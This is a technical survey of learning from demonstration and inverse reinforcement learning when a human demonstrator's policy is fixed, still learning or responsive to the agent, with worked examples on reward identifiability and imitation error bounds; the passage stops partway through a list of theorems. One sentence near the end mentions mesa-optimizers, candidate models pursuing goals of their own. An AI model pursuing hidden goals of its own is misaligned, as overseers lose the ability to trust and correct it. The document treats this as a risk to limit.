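# Learning from a human demonstrator whose policy changes over time or depends on the agent

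## What does it mean for a demonstrator's policy to be fixed, changing or responsive?

Learning from demonstration is a branch of machine learning in which a system (the agent) works out what to do by watching a person (the demonstrator). A robot arm may copy a technician's movements, and a music service may guess a listener's taste from the songs they skip. To learn from behaviour, the agent needs some assumption about what produces it. Most of the theory assumes that the demonstrator follows one rule throughout, although people get better at tasks, find out what they like as they go, and act differently when they know that a machine is learning from them.

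The assumption matters in AI alignment, the study of how to make artificial systems act on what people value, because much of the formal work treats human behaviour as the agent's main source of information about those values. Every theorem that an agent will learn a person's values requires the person to behave in a certain way. If the real person does not behave that way, the theorem is still true but does not show that the agent will learn their values.

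### States, rewards and regret

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state s, someone takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The action earns a reward R(s, a), a number that represents how good the result is. A reward t steps ahead is worth γ^t times as much as the same reward now, where the discount rate γ is at least 0 and below 1. With γ = 0.9, for example, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The action-value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total reward from taking a in s and then following the policy.

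To learn about rewards from actions, an agent needs a link between the two. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, use the most common one, the Boltzmann model of a noisily optimal person:

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)), where the sum runs over all actions a′ open in s.

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best one. The temperature is 1/β.

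A multi-armed bandit is the simplest case. It has a single state, and the chooser repeatedly picks one of several options, or arms, whose average rewards are unknown at the start. Regret measures what the chooser loses by not knowing them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) defines the usual version, external regret, as the total reward of the best single action in hindsight minus the total the chooser collected. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. A person who pulls the bad arm twice and the good arm from then on has a regret of 2, however many rounds they play. How hard it is to keep regret low depends on the feedback. With full information, the chooser sees after each round what reward every arm would have given, while with bandit feedback they see only the reward from the arm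 they pulled.

### Inferring, imitating and assisting

An agent that watches a person may have any of three aims, and a change in the person's behaviour affects each aim differently.

Imitation aims to reproduce the demonstrator's policy. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats the demonstrator's actions as correct answers and fits a policy to them. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function that would explain the actions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents IRL as the more generalizable approach, since a reward can still guide action in situations that no demonstration covered. However, several rewards can fit the same behaviour equally well. Assistance means helping the person get what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a person who wants coffee.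 A robot that infers this desire should help the person get coffee rather than want coffee for itself. The right helpful action may look nothing like the person's own. In a maze example from *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021), the person walks towards a target and the agent unlocks doors.

If the person improves halfway through the recording, the imitator has to decide whether to copy the early fumbling, the later skill or the whole course of improvement. The change may not be a problem for an agent that infers rewards, provided that the person wanted the same thing throughout, and it may even give the agent extra evidence. An assistant has to predict what the person will do next, and an average over their past choices may predict this badly.

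### The three kinds of demonstrator

A fixed demonstrator has a policy π(a | s) that is the same function of the current state at all times. Researchers usually call such a policy stationary. A fixed demonstrator can still be unskilled or unpredictable. For example, a Boltzmann demonstrator with a low β makes many mistakes and keeps making them at the same rate.

A learning demonstrator's policy also depends on the person's experience, and is written π(a | s, e), where e is what the person has seen and done so far. Giles and Chan represent the person's current beliefs as a set of parameters w. A function F turns w into a policy, and a function L takes w and the latest completed demonstration and returns updated parameters. In their simulations, w is a table of estimated action-values that all start at zero. The simulated person chooses by applying the Boltzmann rule to the estimates, sees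 the rewards, and moves the estimates towards them by a running average. The first choices are therefore random, and preferences appear only as the estimates change. Giles and Chan give ordinary reasons to expect people to change in a similar way: a person operating a robot gets quicker at the task, a listener cannot know how much they enjoy a genre before trying it, and someone who labels images comes to understand the instructions by working through examples.

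*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a very small example of a demonstrator who is still learning. A person plays a bandit without knowing the arms' rewards and learns from the reward after each pull. A robot tries to help, but it sees only which arms the person pulls, not the rewards. If the robot assumes that every pull expresses a settled preference, it will mistake pulls the person made to learn about an arm for evidence that they prefer it.

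This definition of a learning demonstrator is so general that, with a suitable choice of F and L, it fits any sequence of policies. Giles and Chan acknowledge this and restrict themselves to learning rules that they consider reasonable. Chan, Curth and van der Schaar (2022) face the same problem in *Inverse Online Learning*, which uses data on doctors who accept or decline donated organs. They let the doctor's policy at time t depend on the current case and on all earlier cases, decisions and outcomes. To learn anything from this, they have to assume that the observer sees exactly the information the doctor had, and that the doctor tends to choose what seems best at the time. They concede that nobody can generally verify either assumption in practice. The second assumption also rules out a doctor who accepts a worse expected outcome in order to learn.

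A responsive demonstrator's policy depends on the agent. It may depend on what the agent has already done, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow in their assistance game, where the person's policy can be any function of the states, both parties' past actions, and the reward, which only the person knows. It may also depend on the policy the person expects the agent to follow. In the model of Kleine Büning and colleagues, the agent commits to a policy π¹ at the start of each episode. The person observes π¹ and then chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, b)), where Q is now the best value that action b can lead to given π¹. The reward never changes, but the person takes a different path through the maze when the agent plans to open different doors.

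Classical IRL leaves all of this out by treating the agent as a passive observer. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) gives network security as an example where this assumption fails, since a defender trying to infer an attacker's goal must also block the attacker, which changes what the attacker does next. A demonstrator can be both learning and responsive. For example, someone gradually learning how a new assistant behaves is gaining experience of the agent itself.

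External regret is also no longer a useful measure once the other party responds to the agent. It compares the agent's total reward with what the best single action would have earned in the rounds as they were actually played. But if the agent had taken that action throughout, a responsive person would have behaved differently, which would have changed the rewards. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) proposed policy regret for this case in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. It compares the agent's total with what the alternative course would have earned after the other party had reacted to it. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) argues that external regret has no natural interpretation against an opponent who adapts. Kleine Büning and colleagues measure the agent against the best policy it could have committed to, given how the person would respond to each one.

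### A changing policy can be one fixed function

Whether a policy changes depends partly on what the observer counts as the state. A cook who salts a soup once, for example, will add salt at one moment and not at another, though the pot looks the same to an observer both times. If the state also includes whether the soup has been salted, the cook follows a single fixed rule. *Chronos* (2026), a robotics paper, describes similar manipulation tasks, in which two different histories lead to the same camera view and arm position but the expert acts differently after each. The expert isn't learning in such a case; the state description leaves out the relevant history.

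Any demonstrator's policy, including a learner's, is fixed by definition if the state is the entire history of actions and observations. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) defines a policy as a function of that history, and notes that such a policy may change qualitatively over time. For example, "choose B twice, then A once, and after that whichever has given the higher average reward" is one fixed rule, even though the choices it produces change.

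Every learning demonstrator can therefore be described as a fixed one, but this description alone is of limited use to an agent. Within a single run, each history is longer than the last, so an agent that treats histories as states never sees the same state twice and cannot count how often the person chose each action there. It needs a further assumption that relates different histories to each other. Cohen and colleagues assume realizability, which means that the demonstrator's true policy is on a countable list of candidates that the agent considers. Without some restriction, the number of demonstrations needed can be enormous. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) proves that with S states and H steps, there are history-dependent experts whose behaviour no algorithm can reliably reproduce from (S − 1)^(H−1) − 1 demonstrations. For 11 states and 7 steps, that is 999,999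 demonstrations.

How often a person takes each action in each state cannot reveal whether they were learning, so the agent also has to look at the order of the actions. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that, under mild conditions, any history-dependent policy can be replaced by one that depends only on the current state and takes each action in each state with the same expected discounted frequency. The substitute also has the same expected reward, which depends only on those frequencies. Their example is a person who repeats one action exactly n times and then stops. The substitute stops with a constant probability at each step, so its runs vary in length, while the person's are always the same length. The theorem applies only to policies that reset their memory at the start of each run, and a person who practises a task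 usually remembers the last attempt.

### What the person expects the agent to do

The agent's past actions can be included in the history, and the agent has a complete record of them. The demonstrator's expectations about the agent's policy are harder to handle, because a person can form them without having seen the agent act.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, explain the difference with self-driving cars. Suppose a car decides at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving presumably gives better results. The manufacturer then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers read about this, and some begin to cut in front of these cars. The experiment with random choices correctly measured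 the effect of careful actions but poorly predicted the effect of a careful policy.

To formalize this, Bell and colleagues let rewards and transitions depend on the policy as well as the state and action, so even the probabilities of actions not taken can matter. One of their examples is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which someone can predict the chooser's decision. Let p be the probability that the policy picks the first of two actions. The first action pays 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing. The second pays 15 with probability p and otherwise 5. For any given p, the second action pays exactly 5 more on average, so comparing the actions while holding the policy fixed always favors the second. But the policy as a whole earns an average of p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p, which is highest when it always picks the first action.

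People respond to a policy they have only heard about. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues had 750 participants listen to songs on a purpose-built music player and randomly gave them different descriptions of how its algorithm learned their tastes. The experimenters controlled the recommendations, so the algorithm's past behaviour could not explain a difference between the groups. Participants told that the algorithm relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants told that it relied mainly on listening time. Some of this could be a wish to please the experimenters, but behaviour also shifted with whether participants expected personal recommendations at the end. Cen and colleagues argue that this rules out such a wish as the main cause.

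In their model, the extra step is that the user's policy depends on which algorithm the user believes is producing the recommendations, and this belief may be wrong. They note that the policy doesn't need the history as a separate input, because one can always include it in the description of the current recommendation. One could also include the belief in the state, but the agent has no record of it. If the designers replace the agent's policy, the belief may change too, so data gathered under the old policy may mislead them about how people will respond to the new one.

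### Six choices

A person chooses between A and B six times, and picks B, B, A, A, A, A. How much do they prefer A?

Suppose first that the agent assumes a fixed Boltzmann demonstrator with temperature 1. If A's reward exceeds B's by d, the person picks A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)). Four As and two Bs are most likely when this probability is 4/6, which gives d = ln 2, or about 0.69. All 15 orderings of four As and two Bs lead to the same estimate. The evidence for a preference is weak, because a person with d = ln 2 is only about 1.4 times as likely to produce this exact sequence as a person with no preference.

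An agent that assumes the demonstrator is learning will interpret the same record differently. The person tried B, tried A in round 3, and stayed with A. The first two choices are not evidence against A, because the person had not tried it yet. Only in rounds 4 to 6 had the person already experienced both options, and they chose A all three times. This suggests they found A better, but by how much is unknown. If the Boltzmann formula is fitted to those three rounds alone, the likelihood keeps rising as d grows and never reaches a maximum. Someone who picks whichever option has given more reward so far would leave the same record whether the difference was 0.01 or 100.

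Suppose that from round 3 onwards the agent made A easier to get, and that this help was worth h to the person, in the same units as the reward. The two B choices then reflect d, and the four A choices reflect d + h. With h = 0 the best estimate of d is ln 2 again. The estimate falls as h rises and reaches zero at h = ln 3, about 1.10. With h = 2 it is −0.52, which means the person prefers B and chose A because it was easier to get. The agent can correct for its help if it remembers when it began helping and can roughly estimate h.

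The agent would have a harder time explaining the change if it had done nothing. Suppose A and B are songs and the person enjoys B more. After round 2, a friend tells the person that the music service floods its users with whatever they play, so the person starts playing A to avoid getting sick of B. The six choices are the same as before, but an agent that searched its log for an explanation would find nothing at round 3.

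## What can be inferred about goals from a fixed policy?

If a demonstrator's policy is fixed, an agent that watches for long enough can learn it as accurately as it likes. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked what reward function the person was maximizing, given their policy. Ng and Russell suggested that answering this could help a machine learn a skill from an expert, or help a scientist find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimizing. They considered both an observer who knows the whole policy and one who has only a finite set of recorded runs.

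Even a demonstrator's complete policy is rarely enough to identify their goals, because a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. For example, if every action in every state earns the same reward, all policies earn the same total, so whatever the person did was optimal.

### Optimal behaviour fits many rewards

Ruling out constant rewards does not narrow down the possible reward functions much. In the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh derives Ng and Russell's condition for the case where the reward depends only on the state and the person always takes action a₁. Let V(s) be the expected discounted total reward from state s onwards. The policy is optimal exactly when, from every state, the average V of the next state is at least as high after a₁ as after any other action. This condition is a list of inequalities,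 and a whole region of reward functions usually satisfies them.

One reward function in that region gives 1 for whatever action the person takes in each state and 0 for any other. A reward function like this can explain any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Replacing the 1 with a different positive number in each state, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) suggest in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, doesn't always work, because a person might give up a small reward in one state to reach a larger one elsewhere.

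*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the full set of rewards that fit a fixed policy. Each reward in the set can be built by choosing any number Ψ(s) for each state. For the actions the person takes, the reward must make r(s, a) + γE[Ψ(s′)] equal to Ψ(s), where E[Ψ(s′)] is the average of Ψ over the states the action may lead to. For every other action, the reward can be anything that makes this sum less than Ψ(s). The person's policy is optimal for any reward built this way, and every reward that fits the policy has this form. If the person has a single best action in each state, the policy limits how the entries in the reward table compare but does not fix any of them.

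Ng and Russell's remedy was to pick the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which can be found efficiently by linear programming. This gives the agent a definite answer, but the behaviour doesn't show that the person's own reward has this property.

### What noisy choices add

A person who sometimes picks the worse action reveals more, because the frequency of the mistakes shows how much worse it is. Cao and colleagues study a demonstrator who maximizes reward plus λ times the entropy of their own choices. Entropy is −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), and it is highest when all actions are equally likely, so λ measures how much the person values variety. The best policy for such a person is

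π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ), with Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] and V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a′) / λ).

This is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/λ, except that Q and V now count the entropy of future choices along with future rewards. Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s), and therefore

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

An agent that knows π, λ, γ and the transition probabilities can compute every term on the right-hand side except V. If it also knew V, it could compute the reward.

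The policy contains no information about V. Cao and colleagues prove that substituting any function v of the state for V in the formula gives a reward for which π is optimal and v is the true value function. To see why, let g(s) be the true value minus v, divided by λ. In the state where g is smallest, g is at least γ times a weighted average of g over the possible next states, and that average cannot be below the minimum. The minimum is therefore at least γ times itself, so it isn't negative when γ is below 1. The same argument at the largest g shows that the maximum isn't positive, so g is zero everywhere.

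Counting gives the same result. With 10 states and 5 actions, the reward table has 50 entries. The policy supplies only 40 independent numbers, since the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1. Ten numbers remain free, one for each state. The policy shows how much the person prefers one action to another in the same state, but that preference depends on both the immediate reward and the value of wherever the action leads.

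Swapping one V for another is what Ng, Harada and Russell called potential shaping in 1999. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ(s) can be any number for each state. When the discounted rewards along a path are summed, the γΦ(s₁) added on the first step is subtracted on the second, and so on, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The total for every plan from s₀ changes by this same amount, so the person's choices stay the same.

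The agent can infer the size of reward differences from the noise in the demonstrator's choices only if it already knows λ, because doubling both λ and every reward leaves the policy unchanged.

### Two rewards for one policy

Suppose a person is at home or in the park, and at each step either stays or moves to the other place. Moves always succeed, γ is 0.5 and λ is 1. The person ends up in the park three times out of four, whichever place they start from. Two quite different rewards produce this behaviour.

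| Choice | Probability | Park-loving reward | Park-hating reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home: stay | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| At home: go to the park | 75% | 1.10 | 3.10 |
| In the park: stay | 75% | 1.10 | −0.90 |
| In the park: go home | 25% | 0 | −4 |

With the park-loving reward, the person enjoys the park. With the park-hating reward, they like setting out for the park and dislike being there, but stay because leaving feels worse. Shaping the park-loving reward with Φ = 4 for the park and 0 for home gives the park-hating reward.

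We can check the match using V, which is 2.77 in both places under the park-loving reward, and 2.77 at home and −1.23 in the park under the park-hating reward. From home, going to the park is worth 1.10 + 0.5 × 2.77 = 2.48 under the park-loving reward and 3.10 − 0.5 × 1.23 = 2.48 under the park-hating reward. Staying at home is worth 1.39 under both. The difference of 1.10, or ln 3, gives odds of three to one. In the park, both options are worth 4 less under the park-hating reward, so the odds are again the same under both rewards.

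The behaviour gives no extra support to the park-loving story, even though that story looks more natural. An agent reaches it by assuming that V is the same everywhere, as if the person ignored where an action leads. Cao and colleagues argue that many IRL methods make this assumption implicitly.

### When the ambiguity does no harm

Skalse and colleagues treat such ambiguity as harmless for a given use if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in that use. Finding the best policy in the same environment meets this condition, because an agent that learned either reward would take the person to the park and keep them there. Data from a perfectly optimal person are also enough to find the best policy, but the agent could not use them to predict how often a noisier person makes mistakes.

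Comparing situations fails the test because the result depends on which reward the person has. If the agent can choose where the person starts the day, home and the park are equally good under the park-loving reward, but home is better by 4 under the park-hating reward.

Asking a person to compare short stretches of behaviour could settle this. Skalse and colleagues show that if the person's choices have Boltzmann noise, unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every move possible in the environment. For example, a person with the park-loving reward and β = 1 would choose an hour of staying in the park over an hour of staying at home 75% of the time, while a person with the park-hating reward would do so 29% of the time. Skalse and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. With no noise, the comparisons would reveal only which stretch is better,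 not by how much. The person must also judge each hour without considering what it leads to.

### Why the same ambiguity misleads in a new environment

People often want a reward function so that they can predict behaviour after something changes. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a Tobin tax, a tax on financial transactions. Investors' past trades only show what they do without the tax, so an economist who wants to predict how they would respond to it needs to know what they want from trading.

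Now suppose that a flood blocks the road, so that anyone who sets out for the park ends up back at home. The person is in the park, and the agent plans with the reward table it has learned. With the park-loving table, it will keep them there. With the park-hating table, staying is worth −0.90 / (1 − 0.5) = −1.80. Going home gives a reward of −4, but every failed attempt to set out again gives 3.10, for a total of −4 + 0.5 × 6.20 = −0.90. So the agent would take the person home and have them repeatedly set out for a park they can't reach.

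The error comes from the shaping term. It contributes 2 of the 3.10 points for setting out (γ times Φ, or 0.5 × 4) because the person used to arrive in the park, where the lower V cancelled those points out. After the flood nobody arrives, but the table still includes the 2 points, because a table of rewards for states and actions has the old dynamics built into it. If the agent had stored the shaping term as a function of the state the person actually reaches, the term would still cancel, since potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics with the same discount factor.

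Rewards that depend on an action's outcome create another ambiguity. Suppose an action has two equally likely results. A reward of 1 for either result has the same average as 10 for one and −8 for the other, so the person behaves the same way under both rewards. If the result worth 10 becomes certain in a new environment, the action is worth 1 under the first reward and 10 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities differ between two environments, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can assign any average value in the new one. Their proof requires rewards that depend on the next state, but forbidding such rewards would not have prevented the mistake in the flood, where each reward depended only on the state and the action.

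### Watching under more than one set of conditions

An agent can remove most of the ambiguity by watching people with the same reward under different conditions. Suppose the person in the park example becomes more patient, so that γ rises from 0.5 to 0.9. They would still choose the park 75% of the time if they had the park-loving reward, but only 38% of the time if they had the park-hating reward, because they would then give more weight to the unpleasant time they expect to spend there.

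Cao and colleagues prove this in general for two soft-optimal demonstrators who share a reward but differ in their discount factors or face different dynamics. Each policy gives its own formula for r(s, a), and the two formulas must agree:

λ log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)].

With 10 states and 5 actions, this gives 50 equations in 20 unknowns. If the conditions differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant, which no behaviour of this kind can reveal. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the ambiguity remains when some shaping of the reward in one environment gives exactly the same result as some shaping in the other.

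Cao and colleagues tried this on a randomly generated problem of that size. They fitted a reward to the policy for γ = 0.95, starting from six random guesses. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not match the true reward. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, they consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, with a small numerical error.

Rolland and colleagues developed a computable test for whether conditions "differ enough". They write the equations as a matrix and compute its rank, the number of independent equations. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. All 100 of their random 18-state environments passed, though random dynamics make the test easier to pass because every action has a different effect in every state. On a grid of 100 squares, observing two demonstrators was enough, one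 whose moves went astray with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.4. Because the rank is sensitive to small errors in the dynamics, they also derive a safety margin for when the agent has to estimate them.

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the reward in an environment with an exogenous variable, meaning one that changes on its own whatever the person does, such as the weather. A person may love sunshine, but they can't choose the weather, so a bonus for sunny days would not change any of their decisions. In an economic model where a firm chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random, the rank was 552, below the 799 required for identification. Identification became possible only when they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, remaining capital and investment. The agent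 then had to find three weights instead of a table of 8,000 entries.

The agent may also not need to identify the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward inferred in two environments is safe to use in a third exactly when watching a demonstrator there would not narrow the set of possible rewards. In a grid world with wind, they could not identify the reward, but after four demonstrators with different wind patterns, a fifth did not narrow the set further. Any reward that fitted those four also produced the best policy under new wind patterns.

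The agent might also be able to choose what it sees. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), the agent acts for a person in a series of tasks and receives a demonstration each time its choice surprises them. It aims to surprise the person in as few tasks as possible. Cao and colleagues note that in this line of work, which assumes people act optimally, well-chosen environments identify a state-only reward up to its scale and an added constant. The scale stays unknown because optimal choices don't show how much better one option is than another.

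A deadline can also provide the variation needed to identify the reward. In the park example, a person with one step left and no reward afterwards would choose the park 75% of the time with the park-loving reward and 96% of the time with the park-hating one. Cao and colleagues extend a result of Kim and colleagues (2021) to show that choices made at different distances from a known deadline identify the reward up to a constant in a single environment, under conditions on which states the person can reach and how. The person's policy changes with the time left, but the reward does not.

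### What the fixed policy contributes

All of these proofs assume the agent already knows the policy. A fixed demonstrator helps most with the earlier step of estimating it. Cao and colleagues estimate π(a | s) by counting how often the person took a in s and dividing by the number of visits to s. If the person keeps returning to every state, this estimate converges to the true probability. A visit on the first day and a visit a year later count equally because both are draws from the same distribution. Cao and colleagues point out that a policy that depends on the time left before a deadline is harder to estimate. The agent then needs many separate runs instead of one long recording.

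In the park example, the agent is estimating the 1.10 difference between going to the park and staying at home. After 10 visits home, the standard error is about 0.73, so the agent can hardly tell whether there is a preference. After 1,000 visits, it is about 0.07. Rare actions take longer to estimate because the formula uses the logarithm of the probability. If the person takes an action once in 100 visits instead of twice, the inferred reward falls by 0.69λ, and if they never take it, the formula gives minus infinity.

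*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds the error of the whole procedure when data are limited. The procedure estimates the policy from a run in which each state depends on the one before, then reconstructs a reward by least squares. The paper also proves minimax results, which concern the best worst-case accuracy that any method could guarantee. Because of potential shaping, many rewards fit the same policy, and choosing the least-squares reward gives the estimate a definite target. More data bring the agent closer to that target, but the person's own reward may be a different one that fits the same policy.

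With several demonstrators, the agent pools its observations of each one separately, so each person's policy must stay fixed within their own environment. Rolland and colleagues suggest that one person could replace several if the environment changed over time and the person adapted to it. Their equations would then hold when the person's policy is already optimal for the current conditions, but not while the person is still adjusting. Counts ignore the order of the choices, so the agent would need other evidence to tell these periods apart.

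## Can an agent imitate a demonstrator whose behaviour keeps changing?

An agent that only copies a person's behaviour doesn't need to know which reward produced it. But the agent's own actions determine which situations it meets next, so a small mistake can lead to one the person never faced, where the agent has no example to follow. This can happen even when the person's behaviour stays the same. If it changes, the agent also has to decide which version to copy.

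### How an imitator's errors add up

In *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm*, Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2019) give the example of a car trained on recordings of people driving safely in the centre of a road. If the car makes slight steering errors, it drifts towards the side, where no human driver showed it what to do, and it may be unable to recover.

Suppose a run lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the agent picks a different action from the demonstrator with probability ε on the states the demonstrator visits. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives the standard bound, which is that the agent's expected total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with T² because the agent has T chances to make its first mistake,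 and that mistake can raise the cost of up to T steps.

For example, suppose ε is 0.001 and the agent never recovers from its first mistake, incurring a cost of 1 per step from then on. The expected extra cost is 4.9 over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200 steps, so doubling the length of the run almost quadruples the cost. If the agent could recover immediately after each mistake, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2. Ross and colleagues note that the quadratic growth occurs in some problems, so no better proof could remove it in general.

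### Asking about the states the agent reaches

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to give the agent examples from the states its own mistakes lead to. The agent first fits a policy to the demonstrator's runs. It then acts with that policy, and the demonstrator says what they would have done in each state it visited. The agent adds these answers to its data, fits a new policy to all the data so far, and repeats. Finally, it keeps the policy that does best on a validation test. In the driving example, the person would show the car how to get back from the side of the road.

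The extra cost becomes linear in T if the agent has a low error rate ε on the states that its own policy leads to and its mistakes are recoverable. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over right after it. Ross and colleagues prove that the agent's extra cost is at most uTε. Their proof starts with the agent taking every step, then replaces the agent with the demonstrator one step at a time, beginning with the last. Each replacement changes the expected cost by at most u times the probability that the agent and demonstrator disagree at that step, and there are T replacements.

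If a driver could correct any drift with an extra loss of 2, the car would lose at most 0.2 over 100 steps with the same ε. If the road runs along a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε.

DAgger finds a policy with this kind of guarantee after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. The proof assumes plenty of data in each round and a strongly convex loss (the measure of disagreement curves upwards at least as steeply as some parabola). The guarantee's ε is the error of the best single policy in hindsight, measured on the answers from all the rounds. With a fixed demonstrator, a flexible enough agent can make this error small. But the person might change their answer for some state from "left" to "right" halfway through training. If the agent visits that state equally often before and after the change, any policy that always does the same thing there will disagree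 with half the answers, however much data the agent collects.

### When interaction helps

More recent theory has changed the explanation of why querying the demonstrator helps. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that the apparent advantage of interactive methods over behaviour cloning disappears if the policies the agent can represent include the demonstrator's. The T²ε bound is still correct, but it takes the error rate as given and does not show how much data each method needs to reach that rate.

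Viano and colleagues find a different advantage, which appears when the agent can represent the demonstrator's action-values but not their policy. The policy may be more complicated because it includes habits that the action-values leave out. For instance, a person may choose between equally good actions in an intricate way, or react to details that don't affect the outcome.

The OVI algorithm learns a policy one step at a time, starting from the first step of a run. At each stage, it follows the policy learned so far to reach the next step, then queries the demonstrator for an action there. From a list of candidate value functions, it selects the one under which the demonstrator's choices look best compared with the algorithm's own. It then shifts its probabilities towards the actions to which this function assigns high values, and repeats. The number of queries it needs grows with the logarithm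 of the number of candidate value functions, regardless of how many policies the demonstrator might have.

An agent that has only recordings can't match this. Viano and colleagues construct a family of two-step problems with only two candidate value functions, in which any such agent needs a number of recordings proportional to the number of states. They also prove that knowing the exact reward function is not enough, even when the agent can ask questions, because the reward function specifies which states are good but not which actions lead to them.

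OVI was tested on four simulated control tasks, where the demonstrator was a trained neural network with 64 units in each layer. Behaviour cloning and DAgger did well when the agent's network was the same size as the demonstrator's, but got worse as it shrank. OVI still did well with two units per layer. In a separate artificial environment, OVI quickly matched the demonstrator's reward, but its behaviour stayed as different from the demonstrator's as it had been at the start. OVI would therefore be a poor choice for someone who wants an agent to act the way a person does, not just perform as well.

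In all these results the demonstrator follows the same policy in every run, and the world restarts when a run ends.

### Imitation without restarts

Cohen and colleagues removed both assumptions in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their agent acts in one unending stream of events, so it can't start again after a crash. The demonstrator's policy may depend on the whole history, as long as it is one of the agent's candidate policies. The agent asks the demonstrator to take over whenever the plausible candidates disagree.

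Each candidate starts with a positive prior weight, and the weights add up to 1. For example, the list of candidates could contain every program that computes a policy in linear time, with more weight on shorter programs. When the demonstrator acts, the agent multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to that action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. The weights don't change when the agent acts.

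The agent then ranks the candidates by weight and treats a candidate as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that candidate and all those ranked above it. The agent's probability of taking each action is the lowest that any plausible candidate assigns to it. These minimum probabilities add up to 1 or less, and the remainder is the query probability θ, the chance that the agent asks the demonstrator to act.

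Suppose there are two actions and three candidates.

| Candidate | Weight | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.600 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Second | 0.399 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A smaller α makes the agent more cautious. With α = 0.01, only the first two candidates are plausible, so the agent takes A with probability 0.5, takes B with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.2. With α = 0.0005, the third candidate is also plausible, so the probability of A falls to 0.1 and the probability of asking rises to 0.6.

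Suppose that the first candidate is the true one and α is 0.01. B happens if the agent picks it, or if the agent asks and the person picks it, so its probability is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, which is 1.2 times the person's own probability of 0.3. In general, as long as the true policy is among the plausible ones, no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if the demonstrator were choosing. A wrong candidate can make the agent ask more often, but cannot make it do something the demonstrator would never do. A post about the work, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, presents this as a way to limit the harm from mesa-optimizers, which here means candidate models that pursue goals of their own.

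### What the guarantees amount to

Cohen and colleagues prove five main theorems. Let w be the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy, |A| the number of actions, and s = |A|α⁻³(24/w + 12).

- Theorem 1 limits the queries. The expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most s. The query probability must therefore shrink towards zero, although the agent may never stop asking altogether. If θ were 1/√t at step t, for example, the cubes would have a finite sum, but the expected number of queries would be infinite.
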